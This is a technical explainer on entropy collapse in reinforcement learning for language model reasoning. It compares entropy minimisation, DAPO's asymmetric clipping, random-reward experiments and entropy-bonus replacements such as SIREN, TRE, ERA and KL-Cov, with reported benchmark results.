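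Zhang and colleagues also trained models with only one kind of update. With only the entropy-raising updates, entropy stayed high or rose, but the model learned less from the reward. With only the entropy-lowering ones, reward improved quickly at first, but then entropy shrank and the model explored less. Much of what the model learns early apparently comes from updates that also make it more certain, so the fall in entropy is probably not all harmful.

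### Raising accuracy by lowering entropy

Several papers from 2025 lowered entropy deliberately. This relies on the right answer already being the model's most likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one lowers the entropy and raises the right answer's share to 47%. Repeating this would push its share towards 100%, without the model having learned any mathematics. If the right answer had started at 30% and one of the wrong answers at 40%, the first squaring would have cut the right answer's share to 26%, and repetition would have pushed it towards zero.

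Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, replaced the checker's reward with negative entropy, so the model was rewarded for being more certain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO with correct answers. The training problems had no labels, but the researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop training.

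Lowering the entropy of each next-token distribution during generation, without any training, also raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.5% to 42.0%.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to minimise its entropy on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, for ten steps. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. They did not train on the answer, but they chose problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which required checking its responses. Results varied by as much as a factor of two between random seeds under identical settings, and the 51.1% score comes from the temperature setting that gave the highest peak.

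Even in these experiments, reducing entropy did not always help. Accuracy peaked at around step ten and then declined while entropy kept falling. Gao and colleagues also applied the method to a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and its average score fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

A related method, EMPO, reduces uncertainty about the answer's meaning rather than about individual tokens. According to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6% without labels.

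The gains depend heavily on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Agarwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with correct answers raised the score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 40.6% to 52.0%. Minimising token-level entropy raised it only to 41.0%, and lowered the score on another benchmark, Minerva, from 22.4% to 19.1%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues observed that the large gains from training with little or no supervision occur mainly in Qwen2.5 models on a few well-known mathematics benchmarks, whose problems may have been in the models' training data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later version of Gao and colleagues' work, addressed this objection by using a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data, and still reported substantial gains.

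### How large were the gains?

Some of the improvement may have come from low starting scores. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families, but also states that the Qwen mathematics models started with scores at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. A model that learns to put its answer in the expected format can gain many points without reasoning any better.

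Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of which rewarded a model's own confidence. In most of the seven, the reported score before training was well below the same model's score in official or standardised evaluations. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could sometimes improve scores as much as training did, or more.

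Standardised evaluations put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500, while Gao and colleagues started from 53.0%. Their trained model scored 78.8%, so the gain is about 15 points against the higher baseline instead of 26. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, pointed out that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score by just as much. On that view, the papers have not been refuted, but they provide too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions.

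Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to increase its entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved its MATH-500 score by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues note that entropy maximisation eventually collapses, whereas their entropy minimisation converges. But if pushing entropy in either direction can produce a large early gain, at least part of that gain probably comes from something else, such as a change in how the model formats its answers.

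### Does the collapse cause the plateau?

The most useful experiments change entropy directly and keep the model, data and algorithm the same. Jin and colleagues did this with an entropy bonus, automatically adjusting its coefficient to move entropy towards a target, much as soft actor-critic does. They set the target at 0.37 nats, the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy continued to rise.

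They also trained models using only the tokens with positive advantages or only those with negative ones, leaving zero-advantage tokens in both cases. In this selection of their results, accuracy is for a single attempt, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy after training (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 (before training) | 20.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
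| GRPO with entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. If accuracy depended only on entropy, as in Cui and colleagues' formula, a model that kept most of its entropy would have stayed close to 20%, but it more than doubled its score. The formula describes training without entropy control and does not predict the effect of adding it.

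The results also count against the idea that entropy collapse limits accuracy. Entropy was 60 times higher when training used only negative advantages than when it used only positive ones, yet accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. Across all 19 versions that Jin and colleagues trained, average accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Differences this small could easily be due to the random seed.

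Some evidence suggests that entropy collapse hurts performance on harder problems. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, ordinary GRPO improved quickly and then levelled off at about 31%, while the run that kept its entropy reached 34%. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark outside the training domain, ordinary GRPO scored 12.4% and the higher-entropy model scored 6.3%. During training, lower entropy correlated with much better single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench, while most of the other correlations were weak.

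Cui and colleagues reported larger benefits from preventing collapse. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. KL-Cov also raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%, though the gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was only 2.0 points. But KL-Cov changes which tokens the model learns from, so the gains may not come from entropy itself. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and performance, and left open whether an optimal level exists.

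The random-reward experiments also led Chen and colleagues to conclude that neither raising nor lowering entropy reliably improves performance. Without clipping, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose and its accuracy on MATH-500 often improved, while with clipping, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined. On harder competition problems, the same model's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, but two stronger models still improved early in training. They suggest that a weaker model facing hard problems may concentrate on a wrong answer, and that lower entropy then makes the mistake more stable.

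Collapse has a clearer effect on the model's confidence. Jin and colleagues trained versions with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value encourages collapse. The lower the coefficient, the more overconfident the model became. It assigned higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between them narrowed. Entropy minimisation depends on that gap because it can only make the model's likely responses more likely. This may be why Gao and colleagues found that the method worked on a base model but lowered the score of one already trained with reinforcement learning.

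## How does asymmetric clipping keep entropy up?

When Chen and colleagues trained a model on rewards decided by coin flip, its entropy fell with ratio clipping and rose without it. Clipping can therefore lower entropy even when the model can learn nothing from the rewards. Asymmetric clipping, or clip-higher, raises the upper clipping limit, which is the part of the rule that lowers entropy. It changes one number in the training objective, and many open recipes now use it. There is good evidence that it raises entropy, but less evidence that it improves models' reasoning.

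### The clipped objective

PPO and GRPO sample a batch of responses and then usually update the model several times on that batch before sampling again. After the first update, the model in training differs from the one that wrote the responses. For each token, the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

measures the difference, where π_old is the model that wrote the batch. If the token has advantage A, the algorithm maximises

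min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. In the symmetric version both values of ε are the same, usually 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Because the objective takes the smaller of two terms, the effect of the limits depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Ratio inside the range | Ratio outside the range |
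|---|---|---|
| Positive | The update raises the token's probability | Above the upper limit, no update. Below the lower limit, the update still raises the probability |
| Negative | The update lowers the token's probability | Below the lower limit, no update. Above the upper limit, the update still lowers the probability |

Clipping stops a token's probability from moving too far in the direction its advantage favours, but it never prevents a move back. Suppose the ratio has reached 1.3. With an advantage of +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The objective takes the smaller term, so it stays at 1.2 however much further the probability rises. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The smaller is now the unclipped term, which still depends on the ratio, so the algorithm keeps pushing the probability down.

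The probability ratio can still move past the clipping limits. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out that the objective is flat beyond a limit, so nothing in it pulls the ratio back. A large step can overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens can change a token's probability through the model's shared weights.

### DAPO's argument

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced clip-higher in *DAPO*, an open training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025. In their first runs with GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses to some questions became nearly identical. They suspected that the upper clipping limit was restricting how much the probability of rare tokens could rise.

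With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round (one batch of responses and the updates on it). The limit never affects tokens with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because 1.2 times their probability is more than 1. For a token at 0.9, for example, the limit would be 1.08. Less likely tokens reach the limit after a smaller change in their logits. Moving a token from 0.5 to its limit of 0.6 takes a logit increase of 0.41, while moving one from 0.01 to 0.012 takes only 0.18.

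The limit applies separately in each round, so its effect compounds. A token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 each round takes 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5. With a factor of 1.28, it takes 16. Actual training would be slower, because a token can gain only if the model samples it in a response with a positive advantage. An opening token with a probability of 0.01 appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 responses.

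*DAPO* also found that the tokens reaching the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. It raised ε_high to 0.28 and left ε_low at 0.2, arguing that a larger ε_low would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. With these settings, a token that moves to the lower limit and then to the upper one ends up close to its original probability, since 0.8 × 1.28 is 1.02. With symmetric clipping at 0.2, the product is 0.96, so the token would lose 4% of its probability.

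### From 30 to 50 points on AIME

The team trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. Each batch had 512 questions with 16 responses each, and the algorithm made 16 updates per batch. The team then added its techniques one at a time. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
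| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token instead of every response | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling replaces questions that the model always or never solves, because they provide no reward signal. The full recipe beat the 47 points DeepSeek had reached from the same base model and used half as many training steps.

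Clip-higher added two points, or about two thirds of a problem on a 30-problem exam. This gain is hard to interpret because the ablation added techniques in a fixed order, so it measured each one only in combination with those already added. Five techniques have 32 possible combinations, and the table covers six. If clip-higher and dynamic sampling have overlapping benefits, the overlap is counted as part of the gain from whichever was added first. Dynamic sampling may also have added eight points only because clip-higher had kept the responses varied enough for many questions to have both right and wrong answers. A run of the full recipe without clip-higher would help separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one. It also doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but a second training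 run might produce a different score.

Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain in the table, but Lian found that models trained with DAPO on the Countdown Game, an arithmetic puzzle, performed best overall without it. The gain from each technique on AIME may therefore depend heavily on the model and the data.

In *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly under ordinary clipping and stayed higher with clip-higher. *DAPO* reports that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance. It also describes an unhealthy rise, which occurred when each response had equal weight and long responses full of gibberish and repetition therefore received too little penalty per token.

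### Why the two limits have opposite effects

*DAPO*'s argument concerns only the upper limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of both. Write w for a token's surprise relative to the average, −log π − H, which is positive for tokens rarer than exp(−H). Under natural policy gradient, the change in entropy in one context is approximately proportional to

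E[A w] + p · E[max(−A, 0) w | below the lower limit] − q · E[max(A, 0) w | above the upper limit]

Here p is the probability that a token's ratio lies below the lower limit, and q is the probability that it lies above the upper one. The first term is the covariance effect of the rewards, which would be present even without clipping. The other two terms correct for the updates that clipping removes.

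Suppose the clipped tokens are rare, so that w is positive. Clipping at the upper limit blocks rewards that would have raised entropy, so it leaves entropy lower than an unclipped update would. Clipping at the lower limit blocks penalties that would have lowered entropy, so it keeps entropy higher. Raising ε_high blocks fewer rewards and lowering ε_low blocks more penalties, so both changes should raise entropy.

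The result depends on the clipped tokens being rare. Park and colleagues explain that they are rare because a pretrained model usually puts most of the probability on one token. That token is already so likely that its ratio can hardly change, so only the other tokens reach a clipping limit. Park and colleagues proved that, under this condition, both corrections have the expected sign with high probability.

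The proof applies only when one token is very dominant. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token's probability must be at least about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. In Llama3-70B-Instruct, the share was between 50% and 70%, depending on the benchmark. The theorem therefore excludes the many positions where no token is this dominant, which are probably the ones that matter most for exploration. It also assumes separate logits for every context and a single earlier update on one sampled token.

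Park and colleagues tested whether the prediction holds on a real model, without these simplifications. They took Qwen2.5-3B checkpoints from several training runs, made one ordinary update, and copied the resulting model and optimiser four times. The copies then made a second update that differed only in whether it used neither limit, the lower one, the upper one, or both. Averaged over 18 comparisons, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Using both lowered it by about 0.0009 nats in a single update, so the upper limit had the larger effect under these conditions.

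### Clipping with no information in the reward

Random rewards provide a cleaner test because they make the covariance term zero on average. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and decided each reward by coin flip. With both values of ε at 0.2, entropy fell. Tightening the lower limit or loosening the upper one raised entropy, and the opposite changes lowered it. With only the lower limit in place, entropy rose during training.

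Entropy also fell under symmetric clipping in small Llama and OLMo models, and with rewards from other random distributions. A weak KL penalty did not remove the effects of the clipping limits. However, a model with randomly initialised weights made nearly uniform predictions, so it had no dominant token. Clipping almost never occurred at ε = 0.2, and even at ε = 0.02 the entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data. This supports the claim that the effect comes from the shape of a pretrained model's predictions.

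With real rewards, the limits again pushed entropy in opposite directions, but entropy fell even without the upper limit. Clipping therefore causes only part of the collapse. The rest comes from the rewards, and clip-higher does not reduce that part.

### Tuning the limits

Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations of clipping limits on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with ε_high from 0.2 to 0.3 and ε_low from 0.1 to 0.3. Changing the limits let them adjust entropy almost continuously. Runs with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32 on GSM8K, but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

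Training was stable when the lower limit, ε_low, was 0.15, but at 0.1 entropy exploded for all three values of ε_high. Park and colleagues suggest that there may be a stable and an unstable regime. If so, small changes near the boundary could have large effects.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems, removing one limit at a time. These are averages over four benchmarks, with standard deviations across three training runs:

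| Limits | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points, almost twice the spread between runs, and left average accuracy about the same. The improvement was largest on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On the easier MATH-500 it fell from 88.3% to 85.7%, well within the standard deviation of 11 points. These results suggest that the extra entropy helps a model solve more problems when it has many attempts, without making a single attempt more reliable. However, three runs are few for such noisy scores, and removing the limit is a much larger change than raising ε_high to 0.28.

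### Why random rewards can improve a model

Clipping may also explain why random rewards can improve a model's maths score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, regardless of its answers, and the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

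Shao and colleagues showed that updates from random rewards don't cancel out, even though each response's average advantage is zero, because clipping removes some updates and not others. They first proposed this bias as a hypothesis, then presented it as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision. The upper clipping limit holds back rare tokens, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

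For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, so a large part of the improvement from training could come from using an existing skill more often.

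The same process could make a model less accurate if it already favours a poor strategy. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of responses without code. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that random rewards lowered entropy in all three model families even though large gains appeared mainly in one. On their account, clipping minimises entropy, and the result depends on whether the model's preferred behaviour is good. Training that minimises entropy directly has the same weakness.

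Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. One turned clipping off, and the other two used a single update per batch so that no ratio could reach a limit. Over 650 steps, these runs did not reproduce the steady rise in accuracy and code use. Their results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance.

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because the same model often improved in their unclipped runs. They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of this model's tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is not decisive, because under random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, while a small bias in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of updates.

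Their alternative explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, random labels reduce the correct responses' total advantage by an average of 4 units, compared with 1.75 if 14 are correct. But in both cases, this is all the advantage they would have received from accurate labels. The explanation accounts for a strong model's steadier accuracy, but not for any improvement.

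A third explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the chat template, the standard formatting around each question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation, which it traces to particular layers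 of the network.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations, since lower entropy would strengthen likely behaviours, and recalling a solution is one of them. Contamination alone does not easily explain one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, in which a distilled Llama model improved more under random rewards than a smaller Qwen mathematics model that may also have been contaminated. The disagreement over unclipped runs is still unresolved, and it is hard to settle with a few runs because results vary widely between seeds.

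### When the upper limit is too high

The upper limit also protects training from oversized updates. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient of ρA is ρA ∇log π, so the weight on ∇log π grows as the token becomes more probable. Without clipping, a token whose probability had risen five-fold within a round would have five times its initial weight, but clipping stops this growth when ρ reaches 1 + ε_high.

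Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on random rewards with clipping turned off. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance dropped sharply. Park and colleagues' runs without an upper limit reached step 210 with reasonable average scores, so removing the limit does not always cause a collapse. The risk depends on the model and on the size of its gradients.

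Too much entropy is also a problem. *DAPO* associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. When a response happens to be correct, a higher clipping limit helps a token that is rare because it makes no sense as much as one that begins a good alternative solution.

### Why clipping does nothing in fully on-policy training

In fully on-policy training, the algorithm makes one update per batch and then samples new responses. The model being updated is still the one that generated the batch, so every ratio is exactly 1, no token is near a clipping limit, and changing ε_high has no effect. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, therefore drops the clip from its objective when there is one update per batch.

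Rewards can still lower entropy in this setting. But Jin and colleagues found that four updates per batch left much less entropy than one did, as one would expect if clipping adds to the decline. Repeated updates could also lower entropy in other ways.

One pass over the data can include more than one update. The settings in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specify one pass over each batch of 32, but split the batch into two parts of 16. The ratios are 1 for the first part, so clipping can affect only the second.

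### Clip-higher in 2026

Several recent recipes still use *DAPO*'s clipping values of 0.2 and 0.28. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) adopts them to stabilise GRPO and encourage exploration. *MechVQA* (2026), which trains models to read mechanical drawings, uses them in one of the three algorithms it compares. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) uses them outside ordinary text generation, with a KL penalty of 0.04.

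*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, uses asymmetric clipping. It has no KL penalty because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for a reference model as well. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) started from 0.2 and 0.28 and varied the limit, among other settings, in a grid of 18 runs. Most of these are small projects that took the numbers from *DAPO*, so their agreement is weak evidence that 0.28 is the best value.

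Some papers still use symmetric clipping. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses a single ε for both limits. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* does too, with ε set to 0.2, but adds a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 0.001.

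## Why do plain entropy bonuses often fail in language models, and what replaces them?

An entropy bonus rewards entropy directly, whereas clip-higher raises it indirectly by letting rare tokens gain probability faster. The bonus has worked well enough in games and robot control to become standard there, but it is hard to tune in language models. A small coefficient does almost nothing, while a slightly larger one can fill responses with nonsense. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many replacements that control which tokens gain probability, how much entropy the model keeps, or both.

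### A narrow range of coefficients

Cui and colleagues tried a plain entropy bonus with four coefficients. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards a reference model also steadied entropy but lowered accuracy.

The range of coefficients that works differs between training set-ups. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, which had worked for Cui and colleagues, but entropy exploded by step 40. At 0.001, the bonus did little to stop entropy from collapsing. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 0.01 on the same model, and entropy grew out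 of control only after about 400 steps.

The bonus in that last run raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.5% to 47.8%. But pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 59.8% to 50.1%, so the extra randomness reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts at each.

### Where the extra entropy goes

The easiest way for a language model to get a large entropy bonus is to make nonsense more likely. A recent model may have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and in most contexts nearly all of them are wrong. Suppose the model gives two sensible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. Moving one percentage point from the first to the second adds 0.02 nats, while spreading that point evenly over 150,000 nonsense tokens adds 0.17 nats, about eight times as much. The entropy of a choice between two sensible tokens also can't exceed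 log 2, or 0.69 nats, while a uniform choice over the whole vocabulary has an entropy of 11.9 nats.

The process can also reinforce itself. The bonus pushes up a token's logit in proportion to −p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy of the distribution. For a nonsense token, this push is tiny at first, and the reward for correct answers easily outweighs it. But if the token becomes more likely, the push grows almost in proportion to its probability. This may be why a coefficient only slightly larger than one that has no effect can make entropy explode.

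Jiang and colleagues examined their model at step 40 of training with an entropy bonus. On a question from AIME 2024, the original model had put almost all the probability for its first token on a few sensible openings. After training, the distribution was nearly uniform, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. The original model was uncertain at only a few positions, often at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that begin a step of reasoning, whereas the trained model was uncertain almost everywhere and wrote gibberish. These are individual examples from a run with a coefficient known to be too high, so they illustrate an entropy explosion but not the effect of a milder bonus.

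### Why long responses suffer more

Even a small chance of sampling a nonsense token matters when a response is long. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token response has about a 63% chance of containing at least one nonsense token (1 − 0.999^1000). The chance is 3% for 32 tokens, 40% for 512 and 98% for 4,096.

This calculation treats errors as independent. A model can sometimes recover from a stray token, which would reduce the harm. But a stray token can also make the model less certain about what comes next, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this leads to more stray tokens, which increase the uncertainty further.

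Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using PPO with different limits on response length. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, an entropy bonus with α = 0.0001 improved accuracy when the limit was 32 tokens but not when it was 512. Raising α to 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens, compared with training without the bonus, and from 64.1% to zero at 512. On the MATH benchmark, weak bonuses helped at 512 tokens, but every coefficient hurt at 4,096 and above.

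The pattern fits the compounding argument, although the losses from a mild bonus were small. At the longest limits, α = 0.001 lowered scores by 0.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on Countdown, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.1 to 0.2 points. At test time, Huang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 70% of the probability. This would exclude nonsense tokens with a combined probability of 0.1%, so most of the harm probably arose during training, when such tokens could spoil otherwise good responses and make the reward signal noisier.

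### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Jiang and colleagues' replacement, SIREN, changes the bonus in three ways. At each position, it takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, rescales them to add up to one, and calculates the entropy of that set alone. Within each response, it counts only the positions where this entropy is highest. And instead of rewarding as much entropy as possible, it penalises any distance from the starting level:

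J′ = J − β (H̄ − H_start)²

Here J is the ordinary objective, H̄ is the average entropy over the selected positions, and H_start is the value of H̄ at the start of training.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN reached an average accuracy of 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. The baseline, a GRPO variant called Dr.GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, reached 44.2%. SIREN's lead was larger under majority voting, which scores only the model's most frequent answer, at 54.6% compared with 49.8% for the best of the other methods. It led by 6.6 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which is two problems on each 30-problem exam.

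The target mattered most. When Jiang and colleagues removed it, entropy rose too far even with a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy fell to 30.6%. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens was not enough to prevent an entropy explosion. One likely reason is that the set of plausible tokens depends on the model's current probabilities, so it grows as the distribution flattens. The target without the restrictions gave an average accuracy of 43.6%, so the restrictions also contributed. SIREN's main drawback is that the designer has to tune the probability threshold, the share of positions and β. Jiang and colleagues tested it only in mathematics and on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

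TRE (trust region entropy) restricts the bonus to the most likely tokens without setting a target. One version applies it to the top two tokens, and the other to the smallest set with 99% of the probability. The bonus depends only on the relative probabilities within the set, so it does not directly push up the logits of other tokens. With the 99% version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.5% to 74.3% on MATH and from 72.4% to 75.3% on Countdown.

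Widening the set of tokens to 99.9% of the probability lowered the smaller model's Countdown score from 67.0% to 65.7%, which supports the view that unlikely tokens cause the harm. The two-token version rewards uncertainty even where only one token makes sense. On Countdown, the average probability of the most likely token fell to about 0.67 partway through training. The 99% version was more stable, and it applies no bonus where a single token already has 99% of the probability. TRE worked without a target and SIREN did not, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

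### Changing the update instead of adding a bonus

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposed ERA, a method that uses no entropy bonus. It averages a response's entropy over the 20% of positions where entropy is highest. If this average is below a lower threshold and the response has a positive advantage, ERA multiplies the logits by k = 2 when calculating the update, and divides the advantage by k to keep the update's size comparable. Above an upper threshold, it does the reverse.

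Multiplying the logits when computing the update raises entropy, even though sharpening the distribution would normally lower it, because the model has already written the response. For example, doubling the logits of three tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 changes the probabilities to 0.962, 0.034 and 0.004. An update raises a rewarded token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so the rise for the most common token shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04, while the rise for the rarest grows slightly, from 0.95 to almost 1. Rare successes therefore have much more influence on the update relative to common ones.

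ERA raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.7% with GRPO to 50.2%. Kang and colleagues emphasise a 37.4% relative improvement on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 12.3% to 16.9%, or by a little over one problem. They report that ERA adds less than 7% to computation and prove, under certain assumptions, that it keeps entropy above a fixed level. They set no minimum entropy for individual tokens because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, and raising their entropy can corrupt the whole response.

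### Restraining the updates that remove most entropy

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods of Cui and colleagues, follow from their theorem that entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. For each sampled token y with advantage A, they calculate

c = (log π(y) − batch average) × (A − batch average)

The number c is large when a likely token belongs to a successful response, or when an unlikely token belongs to an unsuccessful one. Clip-Cov leaves a random 0.02% of the batch's tokens out of the update, chosen from those with c between 1 and 5. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest c and penalises the model for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The penalty applies to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

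On the smaller model, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov each gained about two points over GRPO, while clip-higher gained only 0.2. On the larger model, KL-Cov gained 6.4 points, Clip-Cov 4.5 and clip-higher 1.4. Clip-higher helped early in training, but its performance later levelled off and declined.

Other researchers have had mixed results with KL-Cov and Clip-Cov on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Jiang and colleagues found that KL-Cov scored 0.3 points above their baseline and Clip-Cov scored 1.2 below it. Kang and colleagues found that KL-Cov scored 0.9 points above their baseline and Clip-Cov scored 1.6 below it. Xu and colleagues found that both methods scored about 5 points above their baseline.

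Jiang and colleagues also report that KL-Cov needs extra computation to compare the model with the original one. But Cui and colleagues' version compares the model with the policy that generated the batch, whose token probabilities GRPO already uses, so this should add little computation. A more serious limitation is that KL-Cov, like ratio clipping, has no effect in fully on-policy training.

### Reweighting tokens to control entropy

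*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to unlikely tokens in successful responses when entropy is low. If the batch's average entropy is below 0.3 nats, the method multiplies the advantage of the least likely 10% of tokens in those responses by 1.1. Above 0.3 nats, it reverts to ordinary GRPO.

Such a small change can reverse the decline in entropy because the updates that raise entropy nearly cancel those that lower it. When Luo and colleagues kept the extra weight on regardless of entropy, a factor of 1.01 slowed the decline, factors of 1.05 or more made entropy grow, and factors of 2 or more made training diverge. Even without divergence, entropy settled high enough to harm learning. With the target in place, every factor they tried from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near 0.3.

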